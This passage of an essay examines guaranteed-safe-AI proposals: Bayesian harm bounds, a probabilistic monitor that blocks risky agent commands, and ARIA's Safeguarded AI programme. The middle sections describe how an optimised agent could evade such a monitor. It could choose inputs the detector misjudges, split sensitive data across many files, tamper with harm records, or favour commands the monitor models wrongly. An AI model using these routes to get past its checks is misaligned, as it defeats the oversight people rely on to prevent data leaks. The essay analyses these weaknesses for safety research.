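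The proposal includes a training loop that could widen the gap. To automate verification, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training one model to translate ordinary mathematical language into formal statements and another to prove them. A translation counts as correct and becomes training data if the prover succeeds and the formal statement is as useful for proving other results as the original was. Without the usefulness test, the translator would learn to produce statements that are easy to prove, whatever the original meant. The test makes this harder, but the translator could still exploit errors in the usefulness measure.

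Specifications that rely on records of harm have a further weakness. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories of what a variable shows, either that harm has occurred or that somebody has recorded harm. While the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If an agent tampers with the records, the new data fit the second theory better, so learning from them makes the problem worse. They suggest keeping both theories on the plausible list and counting tampering as harm under the first. The bound can then rule out the first act of tampering in advance.

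### Sound bounds for software agents

Software agents, which are language models that run commands and send files, are easier to certify because their environment is already digital. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for these agents. Before each command runs, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the command breaks a security rule, and blocks the command if the bound is too high.

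In their example, an agent removes confidential details from file a, combines the result with file b and emails it to another company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the email contains sensitive data with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the events may be related. The tool might fail only when file a is sensitive and file b isn't. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest value consistent with the three numbers. A monitor that blocks anything at 0.3 or above would stop the email only if it used this worst-case value.

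Computing the exact worst case takes too long for complicated tasks, so the monitor solves a simpler problem whose answer is never lower than the true worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested this on recorded tasks from two collections. The monitor blocked every command that the exact calculation would have blocked, with hardly any false alarms, in an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. On one of the collections, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 per cent of those commands. The tests don't measure how often real agents leak data, because the researchers generated the input probabilities at random and included only fairly small tasks.

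The guarantee assumes that tool failures don't depend on what an attacker does. Solko-Breslin and colleagues justify this on the grounds that either the tools receive only inputs that an attacker can't influence, or developers have trained the tools to withstand specific manipulations. They leave testing this assumption to others.

### When the agent itself is optimised

An optimised agent can make the bound false without any attacker. Suppose the agent has to send customers' addresses to a supplier, and can take them from a text file or a scanned form. A detector gives the text file a 0.90 probability of being sensitive, but gives the scanned form only 0.05 because it reads scans badly. With a limit of 0.30, the monitor blocks the text file and allows the scanned form. If developers reward the agent for finishing tasks, it will learn to use the scanned form.

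The detector may have been well calibrated when its developers tested it, so that 5 per cent of all files with a score of 0.05 were sensitive. But nearly all the files this agent picks at that score are sensitive. The worst-case calculation doesn't help, because it allows for any relation between the errors but assumes each file's probability is correct. Neither justification for the assumption covers this case. The scan comes from a trusted source and nobody has altered it. This problem arises whenever a policy chooses the inputs on which a checker's errors count.

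Optimisation could also exploit a monitor that checks only the file the agent is about to send. The agent could divide its data among five files, each with a 0.25 probability of being sensitive. Every file would pass, although the worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 1. Developers can prevent this by having the monitor check everything sent so far, but the bound then rises quickly. After 50 files, each with a 0.02 probability of being sensitive, the worst case is again 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this drift towards 1 on long tasks as the main limitation of their method.

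The monitor also needs an accurate model of what every command does to the data, which is hard to provide when agents write their own scripts. If an agent gets more done with commands that the monitor models incorrectly, the agent will tend to use those commands more.

Developers can partly fix this by measuring the detector's errors on files that the trained agent chooses. If they check 300 of these files that the detector approved and find nothing sensitive in any of them, the error rate for such files is at most 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They would have to repeat the measurement after any further training.

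### Whether world models can be good enough

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

A world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount, but the guarantee may then be too weak to use. By the formula from the first section, a system that takes 10,000 steps can have a 99 per cent guarantee only if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most about one in a million.

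A more ambitious reply starts from the most worrying scenarios, in which an AI reliably carries out complicated plans. If an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, the reply goes, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This partly answers the claim that the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict. However, an AI with a harmful plan needs accurate predictions only for that plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every relevant effect of everything the AI might do. The AI's predictions might also exist only inside a network that nobody can audit. And a system can cause harm by accident without predicting anything well.

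They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model merely makes them explicit. This seems right, and the openness is an advantage, since regulators can only challenge assumptions they know about. But this is an argument for using world models in general, and it doesn't show that anyone can build one good enough for a particular system.

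People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour instead. This works well for a robot that has to stop in time however a person walks, provided that nobody moves faster than some limit, but it works badly for a chatbot. If the model allows readers to do anything after reading an answer, it allows them to do harm after any answer, so the verifier must reject every answer. To certify any answer, the developers have to assume that readers won't do certain things.

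The Bayesian bound also depends on a strong assumption, that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues show how the method can fail without it, using the example of a fair coin and two false theories. If one theory gives heads a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the posterior never settles, and the system repeatedly becomes almost certain of one false theory and then the other.

Defenders can point out that certification doesn't require a complete model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. They also suggest certifying the system for a limited period at a time. For some products, such as a DNA synthesiser that can't make certain pathogens, they expect the modelling to be fairly simple. The case for certificates is therefore much stronger for narrow systems than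 for general assistants that talk to millions of people.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved towards narrower systems. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI clarification questions*, the original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

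The plan included policy search. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a project in which a securely isolated AI system would train controllers that a verifier could check against mathematical models. ARIA intended to give a single non-profit organisation £18 million for this work, from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

ARIA changed the plan before the work began. On 28 November 2025, it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected. It decided to stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead expand the programme's mathematical tools for other AI systems to use. These tools include a common language for world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the £18 million project as cancelled, so the agency will not fund the planned version of what could have been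 an informative test of policies optimised against a verifier.

The programme now aims to close the gap between how fast AI agents write software and how fast anyone can verify it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. ARIA expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme has entered a new phase since Dalrymple led it. A funding call on Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* page invited good-faith criticism of the programme's key assumptions.

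Computer programs and chips suit this approach because their designers define how they should behave, which makes them much easier to model than a care home. But an AI agent that writes code until a verifier accepts it is still optimising against that verifier, and software specifications can have gaps too. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input closes this gap.
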